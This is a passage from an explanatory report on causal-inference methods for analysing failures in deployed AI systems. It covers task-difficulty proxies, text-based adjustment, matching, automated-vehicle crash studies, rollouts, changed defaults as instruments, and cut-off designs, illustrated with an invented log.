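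Following the same users over time is a better test than comparing different users. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) tracked 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot during six months of 2024. Those who became heavy users completed more tasks from early on, while individual users' completion rates rose by only 0% to 2%. Differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large as changes within users.

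Much of Anthropic's 4-point gap therefore probably reflects who joined and who stayed. The evidence is not decisive, because the product and year were different and the completion label was poor. Two people labelling the same conversations agreed on only 62% of them, and many "incomplete" conversations had no concrete task, as when a user just said "Hi".

### Proxies for task difficulty

Even narrow task categories leave much of the variation in difficulty unmeasured, so analysts look for a proxy, such as the time a skilled person would need. *BRIDGE* (2026) derives a difficulty scale from models' results and calibrates it to human completion time, so researchers don't have to time people on every new benchmark.

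Tasks that take people longer tend to be harder for AI systems, but the relationship is loose. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, compared estimated human time with the scores of five models. Of the tasks that would take a skilled user more than two hours, 76.3% were hard for the agents, but so were 44.4% of those under 30 minutes. *OSWorld 2.0* attributes this to the fact that even quick tasks require perception and interaction that are difficult for agents. In competition mathematics, *RIDE* (2025) found a correlation of −0.52 between human difficulty ratings and models' accuracy. An analyst who adjusts for human time will therefore classify as easy many tasks that are hard for the system.

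Other models' failures are closer to what the analyst wants. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, estimates an ability θ for each agent and a difficulty β for each task from a table of successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, modelled agents' success on 17 benchmarks, with 5,230 tasks and 497 agents in their main analysis. In their model, an agent succeeds half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty, β. They warn that estimates of β also reflect infeasible tasks, strict grading and familiarity. For example, agents solved one Django task only 9% of the time, and an OpenAI audit had flagged its description for missing information.

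When adjusting for differences between tasks, it is partly an advantage that a measure based on another model's results also reflects flaws such as missing information, because those flaws would make the operator's own system fail too. Familiarity is more of a problem, since the other model's training data may have included a solution that was missing from the operator's model's training data.

If the other models receive each request exactly as the user sent it, long inputs can make them fail too, and adjusting for their failures then removes part of the effect of length. Suppose another model had the same failure rates as the system in the invented log. Its rate on a request would be 2%, 3%, 20% or 30%, and each rate would correspond to one combination of difficulty and input length. No long request would have the same rate as a short one, so there would be none to compare. The other models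 should instead receive every task in the same form, for example with unnecessary text removed.

The operator could also measure difficulty, as defined here, by rerunning its own system several times on each task in that form. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used two collections in which an agent attempted each of 500 programming tasks ten times. Only 41% and 35% of the tasks had mixed outcomes, and the rest always passed or always failed, so a few reruns would classify many tasks correctly. But a task that fails 20% of the time has a 41% chance of passing four reruns in a row. Most requests in a log also have no automatic test to score the reruns.

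Predicting difficulty from the task description takes fewer resources. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) combined text embeddings with a model's ratings of coding tasks on criteria such as how much specialist knowledge they require. According to Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, this approach reached an AUROC of 0.786 on new tasks with only the problem statement, and 0.841 when it also used reference solutions and tests, which deployment logs usually lack.

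These scores overstate how good the predictions are. Krsteski and Meyer show that giving every task the same difficulty still produces an AUROC of 0.715 on their data, because AUROC also reflects how well a predictor separates strong agents from weak ones. When they ranked tasks within each benchmark, their full set of features had a correlation of 0.40 with difficulty, which fell to 0.23 on benchmarks not used to train the predictor. The length of the task text alone had a correlation of 0.09.

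The simplest proxy for difficulty is a model's rating of how hard each request is. On exam questions, *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that models' ratings clustered towards the easy end and agreed more with each other than with students' results. Larger models were not reliably better. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026), which used Brazil's national school exam, describes models as useful for screening questions but not yet reliable for judging difficulty. Both papers concern difficulty for students, so they are only indirect evidence about which tasks are hard for an AI system. In a log, a model may also rate a task as harder because its prompt is long, and its errors would then depend on the condition being studied.

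### What an imperfect difficulty label removes

Suppose a difficulty label in the invented log is right 80% of the time, whatever the input length. Standardising by this label lowers the ratio only from 5.1 to about 3.8.

Long and short requests with the same "easy" label still differ in difficulty. Among those with long inputs, 240 of 880 tasks are hard (27%), compared with 160 of 5,920 (3%) among those with short inputs.

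| Accuracy of the label | Adjusted failure rate, long | Adjusted failure rate, short | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% (no better than a coin) | 19.2% | 3.8% | 5.1 |
| 80% | 15.4% | 4.1% | 3.8 |
| 90% | 12.4% | 4.5% | 2.8 |
| 99% | 8.8% | 5.4% | 1.6 |
| 100% | 8.4% | 5.6% | 1.5 |

Difficulty accounts for a factor of 3.4 in the association and length for a factor of 1.5. An analyst who sees the ratio fall from 5.1 to 3.8 might wrongly conclude that length explains most of the association and difficulty a small part.

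Several raters can do better than one. If three raters are each right 80% of the time and make mistakes independently, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time, which brings the ratio to 2.8. But models' mistakes are not independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested order-of-magnitude estimates and found a correlation of about 0.65 between two models' errors on the same questions, using measures that limit the influence of extreme values. Errors were not clearly more alike within a model family in that study, so choosing raters from different developers may not help much. Neither paper tested difficulty ratings, but a vote among models will probably improve accuracy less than the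 calculation for independent raters suggests.

### Adjusting for the text of a request

Stored requests contain many clues to their difficulty, even if the log has no column for difficulty. The review *Text and Causal Inference* (2020) distinguishes two roles for text. Text can stand in for a confounder that nobody recorded, or the wording itself can be the confounder, as when a vague request both leads a router to choose a larger model and makes the answer worse.

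Raw text is too varied to adjust for directly, so analysts summarise it. A topic model represents each request as a mixture of subjects, such as 70% databases and 30% statistics. An embedding turns the request into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar texts.

Embeddings contain more detail than topic mixtures, but controlling for them may not remove more confounding. Under the model of language in *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (2026), controlling for an embedding is valid exactly when controlling for the topic mixture is. If a simple and a hard database question have the same mixture, neither control distinguishes them. For ready-made embeddings, this equivalence is an assumption.

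The same paper shows that both summaries are noisy for short texts. Their error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of words, so it would be about ten times as large for a 25-word prompt as for a 2,500-word one. When input length is the condition, the control is therefore less accurate for short inputs than for long ones, unlike the difficulty label in the table, which is equally accurate for both.

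Analysts can also tailor the text summary to the causal question. *Adapting Text Embeddings for Causal Inference* (2019) trains embeddings to keep the information that predicts the condition and the outcome, along with the language structure needed to understand the text. *Using LLMs to Directly Guess Conditional Expectations Can Improve Efficiency* (2025) adds a language model's guesses to the embeddings. Using these guesses in double machine learning, a form of doubly robust estimation with flexible prediction models, made estimates more precise in data on online jewellery auctions. Greater precision doesn't remove bias if the text lacks a confounder, such as the user's skill.

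### When text controls destroy overlap

*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a textbook, explains that adding characteristics to X makes it more plausible that the analyst has measured every confounder, but also weakens overlap by making the condition more predictable.

Regression software will still print a coefficient when overlap fails. If all 2,000 hard tasks in the invented log had long inputs and failed 30% of the time, and the easy tasks were unchanged, there would be no hard tasks with short inputs for comparison. A linear regression on length and difficulty would then apply the result for easy tasks to hard ones. It would estimate that long inputs add 1 point to the failure rate of every task, although the true effect on hard tasks is 10 points.

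D'Amour and colleagues show that overlap becomes more demanding as the number of characteristics grows. Suppose half the requests are long, and every request has a probability between 10% and 90% of being long. No classifier could guess the length correctly more than 90% of the time. If X consists of 10 uncorrelated numbers, the means for long and short requests can differ by at most 0.84 standard deviations, averaged across the numbers. With 768 numbers, a common size for an embedding, the limit is about 0.1. The limit is looser when the numbers are strongly correlated.

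Overlap can hold even when X is large, if the condition depends only on a simple summary of X. For instance, an operator might choose the effort setting at random, with one probability for coding requests and another for everything else. The rest of the request's text then doesn't affect the choice.

Even when overlap is good, the estimated probabilities of the condition can be wrong. In *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation*, Zhang and Cai (2025) simulated a condition that depended on one hidden confounder, with good overlap by design. When they estimated the probabilities from many word-like features instead, the estimates clustered near 0 and 1, and the problem grew as they added features. Redundant words didn't affect the condition, so the extreme estimates came from fitting noise, and a larger log or fewer features would reduce them. Zhang and Cai propose keeping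 a small set of words that still accounts for the confounding. They test a set by checking whether the variation it leaves unexplained in the condition is unrelated to the variation left unexplained in the outcome.

More data can't help if the text determines the condition. For example, an embedding that captures the length of a request perfectly predicts whether the request is long. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) makes this point about any concept that researchers measure from the text. The same problem arises when a router chooses a model by a fixed rule from the text, even though the request doesn't contain the model's name.

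Near-perfect prediction is almost as harmful as perfect prediction. *The Confounder Trap* (2026) proves that if the best possible guess of the condition from a text summary is wrong with probability R, then at most a share R/α of the texts have a propensity score between α and 1 − α. If the guess is wrong 1% of the time, at most 10% of requests have a 10% to 90% probability of being long. In the invented log, the best guess from difficulty alone is wrong 16% of the time, and all requests fall within that range.

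Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, propose discarding the part of the text that predicts only the condition. They train a language model to predict each text's outcome with and without the condition, and adjust for those two predictions instead of the text. In the invented log, a perfect model would predict failure rates of 2% and 3% for every easy task, and 20% and 30% for every hard one. These predictions vary with difficulty but not with length, so adjusting for them restores overlap.

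In Gui and Veitch's tests, their method had much less bias than using the predicted outcomes alone, which gave confidence intervals that almost never contained the true effect. But the log contains no outcome for a long text in the short condition, so the model has to predict it from other texts. That works only if the parts of the text that affect failure also occur in short requests. The method also leaves out any effect the condition has by changing those parts.

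The alternative is to change the target population. *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains how to estimate a weighted average effect when the log can't support an estimate of the ordinary average effect. A common choice, overlap weighting, weights each request by its probability of having the other input length. In the invented log, an easy task gets a weight of 0.9 if its input is long and 0.1 if it is short. The weighted failure rates are 13.8% for long inputs and 9.2% for short ones.

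The ratio is still 1.5, but the difference is 4.6 points instead of 2.8 because hard tasks now make up 40% of the weighted population. The 4.6-point difference is correct for that population but would mislead an operator who applied it to all traffic. Requests whose input length the text controls predict perfectly get a weight of zero, so if this is true of every request, none remain to compare.

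## Matching similar requests, users and crashes

Matching adjusts for measured differences by pairing each request that has the condition with a similar request that doesn't, then comparing the failure rates of the two groups. Its advantage over regression and weighting is that people can read the pairs and judge whether the requests are alike.

### How to build the pairs

Stuart (2010), in *Matching Methods for Causal Inference*, separates design from analysis. During design, the analyst chooses the variables to match on, defines the distance between two requests, forms the pairs and checks them, all without looking at the failure labels. The analyst then compares the failure rates during analysis.

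The analyst should match on everything known to affect both the condition and failure, except anything the condition may have changed, such as the number of tool calls. According to Stuart, leaving out an important confounder can cause serious bias, while including an unnecessary variable usually reduces precision only slightly.

The strictest distance measure requires partners to agree on every variable, which soon becomes impractical. Stuart cites a 1947 study by Chapin that began with 671 people in one group and 523 in the other, and found only 23 pairs that agreed on six categories. A common alternative is to pair requests with similar propensity scores, which are their estimated probabilities of having the condition. Analysts can also require partners to agree on a few variables, such as domain and model, and then choose the closest score. A caliper is the largest distance they will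 accept, and a request with no partner within it stays unmatched.

To check balance, the analyst compares the matched groups on every recorded variable, including those not used to form the pairs. If one group contains more coding requests, the analyst changes the distance measure and matches again.

### Matching to the long inputs

Suppose an analyst matches each of the 2,000 long inputs in the invented log to a short input of the same difficulty, using some short inputs more than once. The long inputs fail 19.2% of the time and the matched short inputs 12.8%, so matching recovers the 6.4-point effect of length on failure among the long inputs.

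As Stuart notes, nearest-neighbour matching nearly always estimates this kind of effect, because it matches other requests to those with the condition and discards the ones left unmatched. To estimate the effect on all requests, the analyst would also have to match each of the 8,000 short inputs to a long one. That gives an effect of 1.9 points for the short inputs, and the average over all 10,000 requests is 2.8 points, the same as standardisation gave.

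Matching leaves out most of the 7,200 easy tasks with short inputs. *Rematching Estimators for Average Treatment Effects* (2026) proposes ways to use unmatched data, because discarding it makes estimates less precise. Here, though, the standard error of the 6.4-point estimate is about 1.2 points with or without the extra easy tasks, since most of the uncertainty comes from the hard ones.

Some analysts use each short input only once. The log has 1,200 hard tasks with long inputs but only 800 with short ones, so 400 long inputs are left without a partner of the same difficulty. The estimate depends on what the analyst does with them:

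| Choice for the 400 long inputs | Failure rate, long | Failure rate, partners | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reuse hard short inputs | 19.2% | 12.8% | 6.4 points |
| Drop them | 16.5% | 11.0% | 5.5 points |
| Pair them with easy short inputs | 19.2% | 9.2% | 10.0 points |

Dropping them changes the target population. The effect of 5.5 points is correct for the 1,600 long inputs that remain, half of which are hard tasks. An operator who applied it to all 2,000 long inputs would expect a trimming tool to prevent 110 failures, but the tool would prevent 128.

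Pairing the 400 with easy tasks is worse, because the result is wrong for every population. *On the inconsistency of matching without replacement* (Sävje, 2019) proves that a larger sample doesn't generally solve this problem. If more than half of the requests of some kind have the condition, there are too few partners of that kind, however large the log is. In the invented log, 60% of hard tasks have long inputs. Sävje suggests reusing partners or weighting instead. A balance check would also reveal the poor pairs, since 60% of the requests with long inputs would be hard tasks, compared with only 40% of their partners.

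*Matching Bounds* (2020) points out that equally balanced matchings can still give different results, because they can select partners with different outcomes. The easy tasks with short inputs include 144 failures, and a random choice of 800 partners from these tasks would contain about 16 of them. An analyst who looked at the labels could choose all 144. The partners as a whole would then fail 19.2% of the time, and input length would seem to have no effect, even though both groups had the same share of hard tasks. The labels should therefore stay hidden until the pairs are final.

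### Repeated prompts and close embeddings

If the logs don't record how difficult each request was, an analyst might match requests by their text. The closest match is an exact repeat, such as the same prompt sent once at low reasoning effort and once at high. Attached files, earlier messages and the person asking may still differ. Exact repeats can't show the effect of prompt length, because identical prompts have the same length.

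Many repeats are probably retries after failures, which bias the comparison. Suppose users in the invented log resend each of the 304 failed short requests to a second model that is as good as the first. Just over half of these requests are hard tasks, so about 11% would fail again. In the matched pairs, the first model would have a failure rate of 100% and the second about 11%. The analyst can avoid this bias by using only each person's first attempt at a prompt, and comparing people who happened to send the same prompt under different settings. The result will mostly describe requests that many people send, such as popular templates.

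Embeddings let analysts match requests that are similar but not identical. *Matching with Text Data* (2018) used people's ratings of match quality to compare several ways of representing documents and measuring the distance between them. In its applied examples, word counts and word embeddings did best when combined with cosine distance. According to the paper, raters need careful guidance to focus on the aspects of the text that could cause confounding. In a deployment log, the main one is the difficulty of the request, but raters asked only whether two requests are similar may compare their subjects instead.

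Two requests can have similar embeddings but differ in difficulty. "Prove that there are infinitely many primes" and "Prove that there are infinitely many twin primes" differ by one word, but the first is a textbook exercise and no one has proved the second in more than a century. Sävje notes that matching assumes similar units have similar expected outcomes, and that random points in a space with many dimensions tend to be about equally far apart. A request's nearest neighbour may therefore be barely closer to it than any other request.

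Suppose matching on embeddings pairs half of the long inputs in the invented log with short inputs of the same difficulty, and the other half with effectively random short inputs. The matched short inputs would fail 8.3% of the time, and the estimated effect would be 10.9 percentage points instead of 6.4.

An operator can test whether the embeddings capture difficulty by pairing neighbouring short requests. If neighbours in the invented log always had the same difficulty, a short request whose neighbour had failed would fail about 11% of the time, compared with 3.8% for short requests overall. If the two rates are nearly equal in a real log, the embeddings contain little information about difficulty, and matching on them will remove little of the confounding.

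### The same user at different times

An analyst can also compare requests with and without the condition from the same user or software project. This removes the influence of any user or project trait that stays constant, such as expertise, native language or code quality, even if nobody recorded it. It also helps when some users report more of their failures than others, as long as each user reports the same share of failures with and without the condition.

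The main remaining confounder is the task, because the same person brings different tasks on different days. Suppose the invented log comes from 400 users who each made 25 requests: 18 easy tasks and 2 hard ones with short inputs, and 2 easy tasks and 3 hard ones with long inputs. Each user's long inputs would then fail about 5.1 times as often as their short ones, as in the crude comparison. But if 320 of the users brought only easy tasks and the other 80 only hard ones, comparing each user's own requests would give the true ratio of 1.5.

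The case-crossover design, which epidemiologists use to study triggers of sudden events such as heart attacks, starts from the failures. For each failed session, the analyst picks an earlier session by the same user and checks which of the two had the condition. Pairs in which both or neither had it don't affect the estimate, which is

ratio = (pairs where only the failed session was long) / (pairs where only the earlier session was long)

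The table applies this formula to the 688 failures in the invented log, treating each request as a session and choosing earlier sessions at random, whatever their outcome.

| | All users have the same mix of tasks | Each user has only easy or only hard tasks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Only the failed session was long | 307 | 166 |
| Only the earlier session was long | 61 | 110 |
| Ratio | 5.1 | 1.5 |

Real users are probably somewhere in between, so both designs should remove some of the confounding by difficulty. Also matching on task type would remove more. Comparisons within a project have the same limitation, because tasks in one codebase can range from spelling corrections to major redesigns.

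The case-crossover design is also sensitive to trends. Suppose input length has no effect on failure, but users sent long inputs in 20% of their earlier sessions and send them in 40% of their current ones. Failed sessions would have long inputs more often because they are more recent, and the ratio would be about 2.7. Choosing an earlier session from shortly before the failure reduces this problem. Also using sessions from after the failure would balance a steady trend, but the failure may have changed what the user did next.

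Earlier failures can cause the same difficulty, for instance when a user responds to a bad answer by pasting in more material the next day. Stuart's guide to matching does not cover settings where people move in and out of the condition, but it mentions marginal structural models as one alternative.

### Crashes at dawn and dusk

Researchers have also used matching to study self-driving cars, whose failures appear in public crash reports. Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) collected 2,100 crashes of automated and driver-assisted vehicles and 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles for *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*. They report that crashes of automated vehicles were 5.25 times as frequent as those of human-driven vehicles at dawn or dusk, and 1.98 times as frequent when turning.

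Those two figures come from a smaller set of 548 crashes in California, all involving Level 4 vehicles, which can do all the driving under certain conditions. Abdel-Aty and Ding matched each crash to five crashes of human-driven vehicles at the same location, or at a similar one within five miles, and controlled for road type, day of the week and time of day. The 95% intervals are 2.55 to 10.79 for dawn or dusk and 1.42 to 2.78 for turning.

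A case-control study normally compares people who have a disease with people who don't. Here every case and every control is a crash, and a "case" is simply a crash of an automated vehicle. Before matching and other adjustments, the odds ratio for dawn or dusk is

(automated crashes at dawn or dusk / other automated crashes) ÷ (human crashes at dawn or dusk / other human crashes)

Each of the four counts equals miles driven times crashes per mile, so the odds ratio can be high just because automated vehicles drive more of their miles at dawn or dusk. Suppose people drive 10% of their miles at those hours and an automated fleet drives 40%. If the fleet has half as many crashes per mile as people, and neither rate varies by hour, the odds ratio is still 6.

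Real fleets differ from other drivers in where and when they drive. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Do time of day and day of week matter*, estimate that human drivers with the same mix of places and hours as Waymo's driverless cars would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as human drivers overall. They work for Waymo, which benefits from a high estimate of human crash rates, but the calculation shows why data on mileage by hour is important.

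The share of one kind of crash can also rise because other kinds fall. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) used mileage for Waymo's driverless cars and for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes in which vehicles met at an angle made up 36% of Waymo's crashes and 29% of human drivers' crashes, an odds ratio of about 1.4. Per mile, however, Waymo had 61% fewer of these crashes than human drivers. A study without mileage data would have identified them as a weakness of Waymo's cars.

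Abdel-Aty and Ding acknowledge that automated and human-driven vehicles differ too much in exposure to compare their crashes directly. They still conclude that automated vehicles are generally safer in most scenarios, but the matched crashes can't establish that.

The figure for dawn or dusk has other problems. Abdel-Aty and Ding's supplementary tables show that about 14 of the 548 automated-vehicle crashes (2.55%) happened at dawn or dusk, compared with 4.89% of all the human-driven crashes. The unmatched odds ratio is therefore about 0.5, and matching and adjustment raised it tenfold. The unmatched ratio for turning is about 1.0.

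Matching on time of day leaves little variation in lighting, because most crashes at the same hour happen in similar light. The estimate depends on the few matched sets where the light differed, perhaps because the crashes happened in different seasons. The regression also adjusts for crash type and injury severity, which are both results of the crash. Adjusting for results can create associations, as in the example of tool errors.

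### Mixing kinds of vehicle

Of the 2,100 crashes, 1,001 involved Level 2 vehicles, which help with steering and braking while a person supervises. The matched comparison excludes these crashes, but the paper's descriptive figures include them, and this pooling reverses the result for rain. Rain was present in 2.9% of the 548 matched Level 4 crashes, and the matched odds ratio for rain was 0.335. It was present in 11.2% of all 2,100 crashes, compared with 5.2% of crashes of human-driven vehicles, which makes automation seem to do badly in the rain. Location may explain part of the difference, since the Level 2 records come from a national database and the matched crashes from California.

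The Level 4 records also include crashes in which a person was driving the Level 4 vehicle. In 72% of crashes where a Level 4 vehicle rear-ended a human-driven one, the Level 4 vehicle was in manual mode. If the matched set contains such crashes, its odds ratios partly compare human drivers with human drivers.

Even fully driverless cars differ from one another. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) found that in San Francisco, Waymo had fewer crashes per mile than Uber's human drivers, while Cruise, another robotaxi company, had more. Chen and Shladover considered the samples too small to draw conclusions about safety, but an average of the two companies' crash rates would not have described either company accurately.

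### A different result for turning

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) also compared the mix of crash types without using mileage. It used federal reports on automated vehicles from 2021 to 2024 and a national sample of police-reported crashes. A language model classified each crash from the operator's written account. Turn-across-path crashes happen when one vehicle turns across another's path, such as by turning left in front of oncoming traffic. Their share of driverless-vehicle crashes was 0.23 to 0.46 times their share of human-driver crashes.

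The range reflects different rules for which crashes count. Operators must report even slight contact, whereas people often don't call the police about it, so Jang kept only serious crashes, using several definitions of serious. These definitions can introduce bias too. Fleet operators tow cars that can't resume driving themselves, even if the damage is minor. Reversing crashes looked 10.3 times as common among driverless vehicles as among human drivers when any tow made a crash count as serious, but none remained when only a tow of the other vehicle did.

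The result for turning depends on the language model's classifications, which Jang could not check directly. As a test, Jang counted every crash in which either vehicle was turning left or making a U-turn. These crashes still made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human crashes (0.57 to 0.76 times the human share), but a larger share (1.24 times) after Jang weighted the human crashes to resemble the conditions in which driverless vehicles operate.

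Jang doesn't try to reconcile the turning result with Abdel-Aty and Ding's because the studies differ. Abdel-Aty and Ding estimate odds within matched scenarios, include driver-assisted vehicles and don't separate turns across another vehicle's path from other turns. Jang compares shares of crashes, covers only driverless operation and adjusts for differences in reporting. The point about driver-assisted vehicles doesn't apply to Abdel-Aty and Ding's figure of 1.98, because their matched set contained only Level 4 vehicles.

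The difference in definitions is more important. Abdel-Aty and Ding's category covers vehicles that were turning, including right turns and turns into driveways. Jang's includes crashes in which a human driver turned across the path of a driverless car. Both results could therefore be right if automated vehicles have trouble with their own turns but are good at avoiding crashes when other drivers turn. Measuring the risk of their own turns would require a count of the turns they make.

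### Using struck vehicles in place of miles

Quasi-induced exposure is a way to estimate relative crash rates without mileage data. It assumes that other drivers run into a type of vehicle in proportion to how much that type is on the road. For rear-end crashes, the analyst divides the number of times automated vehicles struck another vehicle by the number of times they were struck, and compares this ratio with the one for human drivers. Jang's estimate is 0.121 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23), against 1 for human drivers.

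If automated vehicles brake abruptly, other drivers may hit them more often per mile, and quasi-induced exposure will make them look safer than they are. Teoh and colleagues' mileage data allow a rough check. In about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars rear-ended another vehicle in 2 two-vehicle crashes, and another vehicle rear-ended them in 13. From these counts, the method would estimate that Waymo's cars rear-end others at 2/13, or 0.15, times the human rate. Measured per mile, the rate was 0.09 times the human rate. The method makes Waymo look slightly worse here because other drivers also rear-ended its cars 40% less often per mile than they rear-ended human-driven ones. Both estimates are uncertain because there were so few crashes.

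In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues call this approach "likely ill-suited" to automated driving. The system controls everything the car does, so it is hard to find a type of crash it doesn't affect.

A collection of AI failure reports could use server outages in the same way. Users of the invented log reported 152 failures with short inputs and about 77 with long ones. Suppose they also reported every outage, and outages hit 1% of requests at either length, giving 80 reports for short inputs and 20 for long ones. Dividing failures by outages gives 1.9 for short inputs and 3.8 for long ones. The ratio between these is 2.0, the same as the crude ratio of reported failure rates, and calculating it doesn't require a count of requests. But long inputs may take longer to process, so outages may interrupt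 them more often. If outages interrupted long inputs twice as often as short ones, the ratio would fall to 1.0 and long inputs would appear no riskier.

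## Natural experiments in deployed AI systems

Adjustment and matching can remove only the differences that a log records. A natural experiment can also remove unrecorded differences, because something unrelated to the task determines which requests have the condition being studied. For example, if a fault moves some requests to another server, and hard tasks are no more likely to move than easy ones, an analyst can compare the two servers without measuring task difficulty.

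A change in a deployed system helps identify what causes failures when the reason for the change is unrelated to how the task is going. A user who raises the effort setting after a bad answer doesn't meet this condition, because they made the change in response to the task going badly. The change must also alter nothing else that affects failure, or the analyst can't tell which alteration was responsible.

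The randomness in a model's word choice can meet both requirements. At any temperature above zero, a model may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. To study refusals, Kireyev compared near-identical opening prompts that the same model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. If two prompts are exact copies sent under the same settings, chance alone determines which one the model refuses. Near-identical prompts are a weaker basis for comparison, because one may contain a phrase meant to prevent a refusal, and users who write such phrases may also be more persistent.

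### Staged rollouts

Operators often release a feature to some users before others. Suppose subscribers get a tool that trims unnecessary text from their inputs before free users do. If the subscribers' requests resemble those in the invented log, trimming every long input cuts their failure rate from 6.9% to 5.6%. Suppose also that everyone brings slightly easier tasks in the second month, which lowers failure rates by another 0.5 points.

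| | Month before | Month after | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Subscribers, who get the tool | 6.9% | 5.1% | −1.8 points |
| Free users, who don't | 4.0% | 3.5% | −0.5 points |
| Difference between the changes | | | −1.3 points |

Comparing the two groups after the release makes the tool look harmful, because subscribers fail more often to begin with. Comparing subscribers before and after the release credits the tool with the easier tasks. The difference-in-differences estimate subtracts one change from the other:

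effect = (subscribers after − subscribers before) − (free users after − free users before)

This gives the correct 1.3 points. Constant differences between the groups, such as in the difficulty of their tasks, don't bias the estimate. The key assumption is parallel trends, which means that without the tool both groups' failure rates would have changed by the same amount. An analyst can test this on earlier months, when neither group had the tool and the estimate should be close to zero. Passing the test makes the assumption more plausible but doesn't prove it, because the trends might still diverge in the month of the release.

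Rollouts can change several things at once. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) describes a plan to give every ChatGPT user a new default model, GPT-5.5 Instant, but to give enhanced personalisation only to Plus and Pro subscribers at first. The model change would cancel out of a comparison between tiers if it affected both groups equally. But paying users could keep the previous model, so the comparison would partly be between models.

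If everyone gets a new version on the same day, there is no untreated group. The analyst can only compare the days before the launch with the days after it, and publicity around the launch may also bring in new users with different tasks.

### Changed defaults

A new default changes the setting only for users who accept it. Suppose an operator lowers the default reasoning effort but still lets users choose their own, and the log contains 5,000 sessions from the week before the change and 5,000 from the week after.

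| | Old default | New default | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sessions with lower effort | 500 (10%) | 4,000 (80%) | 3,500 (70 points) |
| Failed sessions | 250 (5.0%) | 320 (6.4%) | 70 (1.4 points) |

The new default added 70 failures. If it did so only by lowering the effort of 3,500 sessions, it raised the failure rate of those sessions by 2 points:

(6.4% − 5.0%) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 1.4 / 0.7 = 2 points

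This is an instrumental-variable estimate. The default is the instrument, a variable that shifts the condition but doesn't otherwise affect the outcome. The result applies to sessions whose effort follows the default, not to those that would use the same effort under either default (10% lower, 20% higher).

One set of failure rates that fits these figures shows why the distinction matters:

| Sessions | Share | Failure rate, old default | Failure rate, new default |
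|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Always use lower effort | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Follow the default | 70% | 4% | 6% |
| Always use higher effort | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| All | 100% | 5.0% | 6.4% |

Across both weeks, 5.1% of lower-effort sessions failed, compared with 6.2% of higher-effort sessions. This crude comparison makes lower effort look safer because some users insist on higher effort for their hardest tasks. The instrumental-variable estimate has the right sign, but it can't show what would happen if the operator forced lower effort on those tasks.

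The estimate of 2 points relies on all of these assumptions:

- The tasks and users were comparable in the two weeks, so the failure rate would have stayed at 5.0% under the old default.
- The default changed the effort level of many sessions. This is the only assumption that the log confirms directly.
- The default affected failure only through effort. A new system prompt released on the same day would break this assumption.
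- Nobody did the opposite of the default. If 75% of sessions followed it and 5% did the opposite, and lower effort added 2 points to the failure rate of the first group and 10 to that of the second, the estimate would be 1.4.
- One session's effort did not affect another's outcome. Lower effort might free up servers and so prevent timeouts for everyone.
- Lower effort means the same setting whether a user chose it or the default supplied it.
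- The failure labels are correct under both defaults.

Some of these assumptions have testable consequences. Users who always set the effort by hand before the change should have the same failure rate in both weeks, because the default doesn't alter their effort. If their failure rate rises, either the tasks changed or the release changed something besides the default. The analyst can also check whether prompt length, domain and other recorded characteristics stayed the same.

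Even if every assumption holds, the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of about 0.7 to 3.3 points if the sessions are treated as independent. Dividing by 0.7 enlarges errors as well as the effect, and errors grow more when fewer users follow the default, because the divisor is smaller. If the new default had changed the effort of only 7% of sessions, an unrelated rise of 0.1 points in the failure rate would have added 1.4 points to the estimate.

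Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reports that in December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching complicated requests from free users and Go subscribers to a reasoning model, and made GPT-5.2 Instant their default. OpenAI could use this change as an instrument to estimate the effect of reasoning on failures, with other subscribers as a comparison group. But if GPT-5.2 Instant also replaced an older default, the change would affect simple requests too, and the estimate would mix the loss of reasoning with the new model's other effects. Claude Code presents a similar problem, because Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) lists both a 2026 change to the default effort and a caching bug among the causes of users' complaints.

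Routing can serve as an instrument in the same way. A load balancer spreads requests over many servers, and if some of them run different software, the choice of server may be unrelated to the task. The analyst has to check how requests are assigned, though, because many load balancers favor a server that has already processed the beginning of a prompt, so requests from one conversation or one company's template tend to go to the same server.

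### Cut-offs

Some systems treat requests differently once they pass a fixed limit. Suppose an operator sends inputs of more than 200,000 tokens to a separate server with a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). An input of 200,100 tokens is hardly different from one of 199,900, so a sudden jump in failures at the limit is probably due to the server. This is a regression discontinuity design, and its estimate is

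effect = failure rate just above the limit − failure rate just below it

To find the two rates, the analyst fits a separate line to the requests on each side of the limit and compares the lines at the limit. Suppose the failure rate rises steadily by 0.05 percentage points per thousand tokens, reaches 10% at the limit and then jumps to 13%. Comparing all inputs within 20,000 tokens of the limit gives 13.5% above and 9.5% below. That 4-point difference includes 1 point from the gradual rise. The fitted lines give the correct difference of 3 points.

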